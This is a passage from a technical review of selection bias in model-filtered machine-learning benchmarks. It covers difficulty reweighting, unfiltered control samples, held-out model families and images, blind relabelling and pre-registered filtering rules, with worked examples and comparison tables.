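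Suppose a team measured the original shares of 60%, 30% and 10% with old models but sorts the filtered images with newer ones. The newer models move 20 of every 50 hard images into the medium level, which lowers the tested model's accuracy there from 70% to 54%. The recovered score is then about 76% instead of 81%. Using the newer models for both sets would avoid this error, but the resulting curve would not be comparable with older ones.

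If a team sorts a single pool of images once by difficulty score and then draws at random within each measured level, the correction still works even if random error puts some images in the wrong level. Such error becomes a problem when images from different sources share a level, as Engstrom and colleagues showed for ImageNetV2.

Recent papers differ in which models they use to measure difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect leaked test questions, uses models that are older than the benchmark or have verified clean training data. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, bases its difficulty weights on the systems it evaluates. If a share p of their attempts passes a check, the check gets a weight of 1.1 − p. A check that no attempt passes therefore counts 11 times as much as one that every attempt passes. The benchmark's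 creators then freeze the weights so that published scores don't change when new systems arrive. But a different first group of systems would have produced different weights, and a check that the first group failed because of a shared weakness will keep its high weight.

The hardest level can also contain images that nobody could reasonably classify. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say in their appendix that people would struggle with or misclassify the sample images shown for that level. A higher score on that level may therefore not mean that a model recognises objects better.

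### Difficulty-adjusted scores since 2025

Some newer benchmarks weight their results by difficulty for a different purpose. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual mathematics test, gives its four difficulty levels weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model with accuracies of 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% from the easiest level to the hardest would score 31%, compared with 52.5% if all levels counted equally. The designers chose these weights because they consider it unfair to count an easy problem as much as a very hard one. The weighted score does not estimate how often the model would be right on any natural mix of problems.

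Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing the whole difficulty curve, or the area under it for a single number. The area barely depends on the mix of test images. For the convolutional network trained on the simple version of CIFAR-10, it was 77.2% on the adversarial images and 77.6% on the original ones, although accuracy differed by almost eight points. But the area weights each part of the difficulty scale equally, which may not match the original distribution. In the three-level example, the equally weighted average is 65%, not 81%.

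Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, bound how much a difference in the mix of question difficulty can distort a comparison between two models. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. W is the average distance questions would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of interest, and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes along it. The gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the distribution of interest by at most L × W. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is 0.164 when the target is an even spread of difficulty. If L is at most 20 points per unit of difficulty, the distortion is at most 3.3 points, so a 4-point lead can't reverse.

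This guarantee assumes that a model's accuracy depends only on the difficulty of the questions, so it doesn't cover selection by one filter model. Sun and colleagues measured 25 language-model benchmarks and found that 10 had a W of at least 0.10 relative to an even spread. They argue that an even spread is the safest target when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, but not when researchers know which mix they care about.

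Sun and colleagues also measured gaps between the difficulty levels of test problems. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps cover about half of the difficulty scale. An improvement that falls entirely inside one gap could go unnoticed however often researchers repeat the test. To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing problems, which people then checked. Adding three new problems per benchmark reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by about a third. The rewritten problems can help detect progress, but they aren't a random sample of the original problems at their difficulty level, so they could bias a recovered score.

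For most of the benchmarks, the difficulty estimates came from 12 language models. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the estimates, and the new ones had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the originals. This suggests that no single model had much influence, but removing a whole model family could have a larger effect.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid the dependence on a group of models altogether. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The ratings don't change when stronger models appear. They were also better than the comparison methods at predicting whether 15 language models would answer new questions correctly,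 especially on unfamiliar tasks.

Some descriptions of difficulty work less well. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as school grade or question length mostly had little relation to how hard a question was for language models. On one mathematics set, problems with more reasoning steps were slightly easier for the models.

Separate scales could also help with the random-sample condition, because two questions with the same overall difficulty may be hard for different reasons. But reweighting on separate scales requires far more data. Even with two levels per scale, 18 scales have 262,144 possible combinations, about 16 times the number of questions that Zhou and colleagues rated. Researchers would have to reweight on a few scales, and the correction would miss differences on the others.

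## Which curation and held-out practices reduce the bias?

The most useful practice is to set aside a random sample of the pool before any model filters it, and to score every model on that sample too. This shows how large the selection bias is, whereas other practices only try to prevent it. Choosing examples with a model family that isn't in the comparison reduces the family penalty but doesn't remove it. A secret test set stops developers from tuning to the test images, but it doesn't remove bias from how the organisers chose those images. The evidence for random sampling is good, while most other practices are supported only by arithmetic or a single example.

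### Random samples and published image lists

Drawing images at random keeps researchers from favouring clear, easy or convenient ones. The researchers number every eligible image, draw a sample using a random seed, and publish both the seed and the identifiers of the images drawn. Others can then repeat the draw and test new models on the same images.

Ozbulak and colleagues drew a random sample of their images 10,000 times, and the average result closely matched the result for all the images. Published image lists let separate studies use the same test set. For example, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compared nine transfer attacks on *RobustBench*'s fixed list of ImageNet images.

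Each score also needs a confidence interval. For a random sample, the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 60% accuracy, that is about 3 points either way with 1,000 images and 1.4 points with 5,000. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not selection bias, so even a narrow one can lie far from the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

A stratified sample takes a set number of images from each group. For its CIFAR-10 test, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* drew 100 random images from each of the ten classes. This guarantees the right mix of classes but adds little precision. If a model scores 70% on half of the classes and 50% on the other half, stratifying a 1,000-image sample lowers the standard error only from 1.55 to 1.52 percentage points.

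Grouping images by difficulty helps more. With 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard images, and accuracies of 95%, 70% and 30%, the standard error falls from 1.24 to 1.06 points. A team can form the groups from one model's errors without biasing the result, as long as each group keeps its share of the pool.

Some benchmarks report a median, which has a large sampling error when there are few images. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned competition that would score models and attacks by the median size of the change needed to fool a model. In regular evaluation rounds, the organisers would first test all entries on ten images and drop the worse half of the entries. A 95% interval for the median runs from about the second-smallest value to the second-largest with ten images, and from about the 228th value to the 273rd with the 500 images planned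 for the final. Comparisons between entries would be more precise than these intervals because all entries would face the same images.

Random sampling takes almost no effort, but it can't undo earlier filtering of the pool, and developers can tune their methods to the sampled examples if the list is public.

### An unfiltered control sample

A team can measure a filter's effect by drawing a random control sample from the pool before filtering and scoring every model on both the control and filtered sets. The control images need the same human checks for correct labels and clarity as the filtered images. Otherwise, the two sets will also differ in how many bad labels they contain.

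A team that has already scored a model on every image the filter kept can save effort by sampling only the images it removed. If the filter kept a share k of the pool, then

accuracy on the pool = k × (accuracy on kept images) + (1 − k) × (accuracy on removed images).

Suppose the filter keeps 1,500 of 10,000 images. A model scores 35% on those and 96% on a random sample of 500 removed images. Its accuracy on the whole pool is about 0.15 × 35 + 0.85 × 96 = 86.9%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. A random sample of 500 images from the whole pool would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

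The formula requires k, which is one reason to publish how many images each step removed. For a benchmark with several selection steps, such as ImageNet-A, a team needs a sample of the images removed at each step, and each step adds one term to the formula.

The best evidence for a control comes from studies that scored models on the full dataset. Phang and colleagues found that models dropped several places in the rankings when their own base model did the filtering. They could detect this only because they had also ranked all 18 models on the unfiltered datasets. They also advise against judging a filtered dataset's difficulty by the filter model's own score, which overstates the difficulty for other models.

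Mehrbakhsh and colleagues explain that reweighting by difficulty can sometimes replace a control, but only if the images kept at each difficulty level are a random sample of that level. Removing fragile images is not a substitute, because it changes which images the score applies to.

A control sample requires checking and running a few hundred to a few thousand extra images. It doesn't correct for bias in the pool itself, because the control images come from the same source as the rest, such as a website for wildlife enthusiasts.

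### Filtering with several unrelated families

Using filter models from several families spreads the family penalty across them. Phang and colleagues suggested either combining several models in one filter or weighting the examples that different filters select. They tested neither method and warned that using several models would require much more computation. It also wouldn't reduce the share of examples with disputed labels, because such examples survived whichever model did the filtering.

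The rule for combining the models affects which models the benchmark penalizes most. Suppose F and G each miss 1,000 images in a pool of 10,000, and a weaker model, H, misses 3,000. If the team keeps every image that at least one of them misses, the set has at most 5,000 images, and H misses at least 60% of them. Most of the penalty would then fall on models related to H.

If the team keeps only images that all three classifiers miss, all three will score zero. Many of the images will probably also have wrong labels, as Guo found for the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all missed.

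A safer rule is to draw the same number of images at random from each filter model's errors and report a separate score for each set. If a model does badly only on the set drawn from a related model's errors, the cause is probably a family penalty. No one seems to have compared the three rules on the same pool, so this recommendation is based only on argument.

### Held-out model families

To compare model families A and B, a team can choose the examples with a third family, C, so that neither A nor B starts with a score of zero. This is much fairer than filtering with A or B, but it still favours whichever of them makes errors less like C's.

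Suppose classifiers A, B and C each classify 8,000 of 10,000 images correctly. Of the 2,000 images that C misses, A misses 1,200 of them and B misses 800 of them.

| Images | Number | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is wrong | 2,000 | 40% | 60% |
| C is right | 8,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 80% | 80% |

On the images that C misses, B leads by 20 points even though it is no better than A on the pool. If the team instead keeps the images that C gets right, A leads by 5 points. Both leads come entirely from the resemblance between A and C.

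When all three models have the same error rate e, B's false lead on C's errors is

(1 − e) × (r_AC − r_BC),

where r_AC is the correlation between the right and wrong answers of A and C, and r_BC is the same for B and C. In the table these are 0.5 and 0.25, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 points. Even correlations of 0.55 and 0.50 would give B a false lead of 4 points. A team should therefore measure both correlations on the control sample before it trusts a small lead.

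Repeating the test with other held-out families also helps. If B leads by a similar amount whether C, D or E is used to choose the examples, resemblance to one filter can't explain the lead. All three might still resemble A more than B, for example if B is the only model with an unusual design, but the correlations would show this too.

When a benchmark compares every major model family, none is left to filter the images. The team can then rotate the filter, comparing each pair of families only on images filtered using the other families. But each pair is then tested on different images, so A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. Each additional filter also takes more compute.

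Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, tried the simplest version of this idea when they extended a test of social bias in language models. Each item pairs a factual sentence with a generalisation about a social group, and the right answer is always that the generalisation neither follows from the fact nor contradicts it. They used a version of BERT-Large to generate new words for the generalisations, ran the new items through ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, and kept those that at least one model got wrong. They left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filter to test whether the items were also hard for it.

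The table gives accuracy on both versions, calculated from the error shares that the paper reports.

| Model | Role | Original test | Extended test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Filter | 97.4% | 67.3% | 30 |
| BART | Filter | 96.4% | 60.2% | 36 |
| ALBERT | Held out | 95.7% | 68.9% | 27 |
| ELECTRA | Filter | 91.8% | 33.7% | 58 |

ALBERT came third of four on the original test and first on the extended one. Baldini and colleagues emphasise that its accuracy still fell a long way, and conclude that existing models can help build tests that will challenge new ones. The result supports that conclusion, but ALBERT's rise in rank could also be explained by the filter penalising the other three models. The filter kept only items that at least one of those three got wrong, so their average accuracy on those items could not exceed 66.7%, while ALBERT had no such limit. The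 limit doesn't apply to the copies the researchers later added with the social groups swapped.

The filter probably hurt ELECTRA most because ELECTRA was the weakest of the three models. The filter kept any item that at least one model got wrong, so the model with the most errors accounted for the most kept items.

One held-out model isn't enough to determine how large the penalty is. ALBERT leads RoBERTa by less than two points, and many of the items differ by only a word or two, so the lead could be chance. ALBERT is also a lighter version of BERT, and RoBERTa is BERT with a better training procedure, so the held-out model was closely related to one used in the filter. An unrelated model's score might have dropped even less.

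Two additions would have made the experiment more informative. Testing ALBERT on a random sample of the new items, drawn before filtering, would show how much of its drop came from the new wording alone. Repeating the filtering with each of the four models held out in turn would show whether the held-out model usually rises in the ranking.

*IDATA* (2026) reports a transfer attack's average success rate over all target models except the one on which the attack was made. This excludes the easiest target but keeps similar ones. The targets include ViT-B and two DeiT models, which are all vision transformers, so the DeiT models would probably raise the average for an attack made on ViT-B. Leaving out the whole family would better estimate the attack's success on unfamiliar models.

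### Held-out images

Holding out an image set keeps developers from tuning to those images, but it doesn't reduce selection bias. Developers who repeatedly see their scores on the same images will keep the changes that happen to help on them. They can't do this if the images stay secret until the end.

In the 2017 competition on attacks and defences, Kurakin and colleagues gave participants 1,000 new images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final evaluation.

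The organisers used a classifier to label these images, then checked the labels by hand. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper about a later competition, gives the same account but mentions "classifiers". It takes most of its details from the organisers' own chapter, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither account names the classifier or explains what happened to images it labelled wrongly. If the organisers corrected the labels and kept those images, the classifier's errors had little effect on the selection. If they discarded them, the competition used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

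Suppose a benchmark excluded every image that a classifier mislabelled, and the classifier had labelled 75% of the collected images correctly. Another model with 75% accuracy on all the images might get 90% of the kept ones right and 30% of the discarded ones. If the kept images were split into a public set and a secret set, this model would score about 90% on both, 15 points above its accuracy on all the images. The matching scores would show that nobody had tuned the model to the public images, but only a test on all the collected images, including the discarded ones, could reveal the 15-point difference.

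The public set has since become a standard test. Three papers from 2026 use its 1,000 images to evaluate transfer attacks: *IDATA*, the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and the study of perspective-invariant attacks. The organisers released these images for development, so testing on them no longer protects against tuning.

Even honest tuning can inflate a result. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of an attack, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring setting will on average look about 1.3 points better than it is. Several attacks in the review differ by less than that. Testing the chosen setting on a new random set of images, used only once, would remove this advantage. *IDATA* also tests on two other datasets, of birds and cars, which is a useful check if its developers didn't tune on them.

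The 2018 challenge had a stronger design. Brendel and colleagues planned to release 500 images for development and keep 4,500 secret, with eight groups of 500 for intermediate evaluations and one group of 500 for the final. Participants could submit one entry per track every day for four months and see its score on a fixed set of images, so they risked tuning their models to those images. The final used new images to protect the last ranking from this tuning. Models also had to process each image separately, so they couldn't memorise an original image and later recognise an altered version.

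The organisers collected the images themselves, but their plan doesn't explain how they chose them, so a reader can't tell whether the 4,500 secret images favour any model.

Secrecy also makes labelling errors harder to find. Outsiders found wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because they could read the questions, but only the organising team can check a secret set. Brendel and colleagues planned to release the evaluation images when they announced the results, which allows outside checks afterwards but means that each new competition needs new images.

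### Photographs taken to a plan

The creators of ObjectNet (2019) avoided a filter model altogether by taking photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

ResNet-50 is less than half as accurate on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, but it keeps the clear lead over AlexNet that it lost on ImageNet-A. This suggests that planned photographs can make a test difficult without penalising one model family, though ObjectNet and ImageNet-A also differ in their classes and in where their photographs came from.

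A planned design also makes it easier to tell why a model fails. If the same kinds of object appear against several backgrounds, from the same viewpoints and at the same rotations, a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from the background. CounterAnimal's photographs came from the internet, so their backgrounds changed together with pose and distance.

Taking new photographs costs far more than downloading them, and some subjects, such as wild animals, can't be posed. The score also reflects an artificial mix of conditions. If every rotation gets the same number of photographs, an upside-down chair counts as much as an upright one, although most people rarely photograph upside-down chairs. To estimate accuracy on ordinary photographs, researchers would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs in them.

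### Relabelling without knowing which images survived

Selecting images whose labels a model disagreed with raises the share of wrong labels, so people need to check the selected images. Annotators should see these images mixed in random order with images drawn at random from the unfiltered pool, without knowing which are which. If they know that a model disagreed with every label, they may look harder for mistakes or become too willing to defend the original label. The randomly drawn images provide a baseline for how often the same annotators reject labels on unfiltered images.

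Suppose annotators reject 20% of the labels on 500 images that passed the filter and 4% on 500 random images from the unfiltered pool. The filter appears to have made rejected labels about five times as common. If they reject 20% of both, either the whole pool is poorly labeled or the annotators are too strict, and the filter isn't the cause.

A filtered set can need a lot of manual checking. In Baldini and colleagues' study, one researcher spent about 16 hours reviewing the more than 5,000 different sentences that passed the filter. The researcher judged 3,776 valid, 1,307 invalid and 156 incoherent, so 28% were removed. Two researchers then checked the 7,888 items built from the valid sentences. They agreed on 93.7%, and the team deleted the rest, about 500 items. But the researchers checked only items that had passed the filter, so the counts don't show how much of the problem came from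 filtering and how much was already in the language model's output. Deleting disputed items also makes the remaining test less ambiguous than the original pool.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed guidelines for a related task, in which people judge whether an image looks altered. It recommends calculating the required number of participants in advance, testing whether they understand the task, and checking that they pay attention. Instructions should not hint at the expected answer, and participants should not see the eligibility rules, because they might misrepresent themselves to qualify. The same advice applies to checking labels, though the study didn't test it for that purpose.

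Their figures also give a rough idea of the cost. They suggest 18-minute sessions at £9 an hour, or £2.70 per participant. Their 346 participants gave more than 34,000 ratings, about 100 each, so ten judgements on each of 1,000 images would cost about £270 before fees. The real cost would be higher because choosing among 1,000 classes takes longer than rating whether a picture looks altered.

Annotators should also be able to accept several labels for an image. Fazlija and colleagues define a successful attack only for images with exactly one correct label, because an attacker could otherwise claim success by moving the model from one valid answer to another. This rule makes sense for judging an attack, but leaving out every image with more than one valid label is another selection step, so the team should report how many it removed.

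There is good evidence for relabelling, since several studies have found more faults among the hardest examples. The case for hiding which images survived the filter rests mostly on general reasoning about how people make judgements. Correct labels don't remove the family penalty, because the filter still keeps the images that are hard for one model.

### A selection rule fixed in advance

A team that sees the results before it fixes its filtering rule can choose the one whose results it prefers, perhaps without noticing. In the experiments by Le Bras and colleagues, a team that chose the filter afterwards could have more than doubled RoBERTa's lead over BERT while publishing only correct numbers.

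The remedy is to publish the full rule before anyone tests the models that the benchmark will compare. The rule should include the following:

- the source of the images, the classes and the final number of images
- the exact filter model, with a link to its weights, and the way it resizes and crops images
- the confidence threshold and what happens to images near it
- the random seed and the instructions for annotators
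- which models and families the team will leave out of the filter

The exact version matters because even retrained copies of one model differ, which is one reason published ImageNet-A scores for ResNet-50 vary. The 2017 competition's organisers didn't name the classifier that labelled the images, so nobody can now check whether a defence resembled it.

Fixing the rule in advance has almost no downside, except that the team loses some flexibility if the first version works badly. The team can still change the rule, but should publish the old and new results together. No study seems to have compared benchmarks with fixed and flexible rules, so the support for this practice comes from argument and from examples such as RoBERTa's changing lead. A rule fixed in advance can also be a bad one. If the rule is to keep only examples that one model gets wrong, the benchmark will still penalise that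 model and related models.

### The practices side by side

| Practice | Bias it addresses | How to do it | Evidence | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified sample | Picking images by hand or convenience | Publish the seed, image list and confidence intervals | Strong: repeated draws match the full set on average | Very low | Earlier filters; tuning to a public list |
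| Unfiltered control sample | All effects of filtering | Score models on random images from before the filter; publish counts for each step | Strong where full datasets were scored | Extra checking and computing | Bias in the pool itself |
| Several filter families | Penalty on a single family | Draw equally from each family's errors and report each part | Argument; Phang and colleagues proposed a similar approach without testing it | Several filters to run | Shared errors; disputed labels |
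| Held-out families | Penalty on the compared families | Let other families choose the examples and measure error correlations | Arithmetic and one small test by Baldini and colleagues | Grows with the number of filters | Unequal resemblance to the filter |
| Held-out images | Tuning to the test | Keep images secret and use fresh ones in the final | Used in the 2017 competition; the case rests mainly on statistics | New images each time; no outside label checks | All selection bias |
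| Photographs taken to a plan | Selection by a model's errors | Set background, rotation and viewpoint in advance | Moderate: ObjectNet is hard without a filter | High | An artificial mix of conditions |
| Blind relabelling | Concentrated wrong labels | Mix survivors with random images | Good for relabelling, argument for blinding | Paid annotators | Family penalty |
| Rule fixed in advance | Choosing the rule by its results | Publish every step and the exact model version first | Argument | Very low | A biased rule stays biased |
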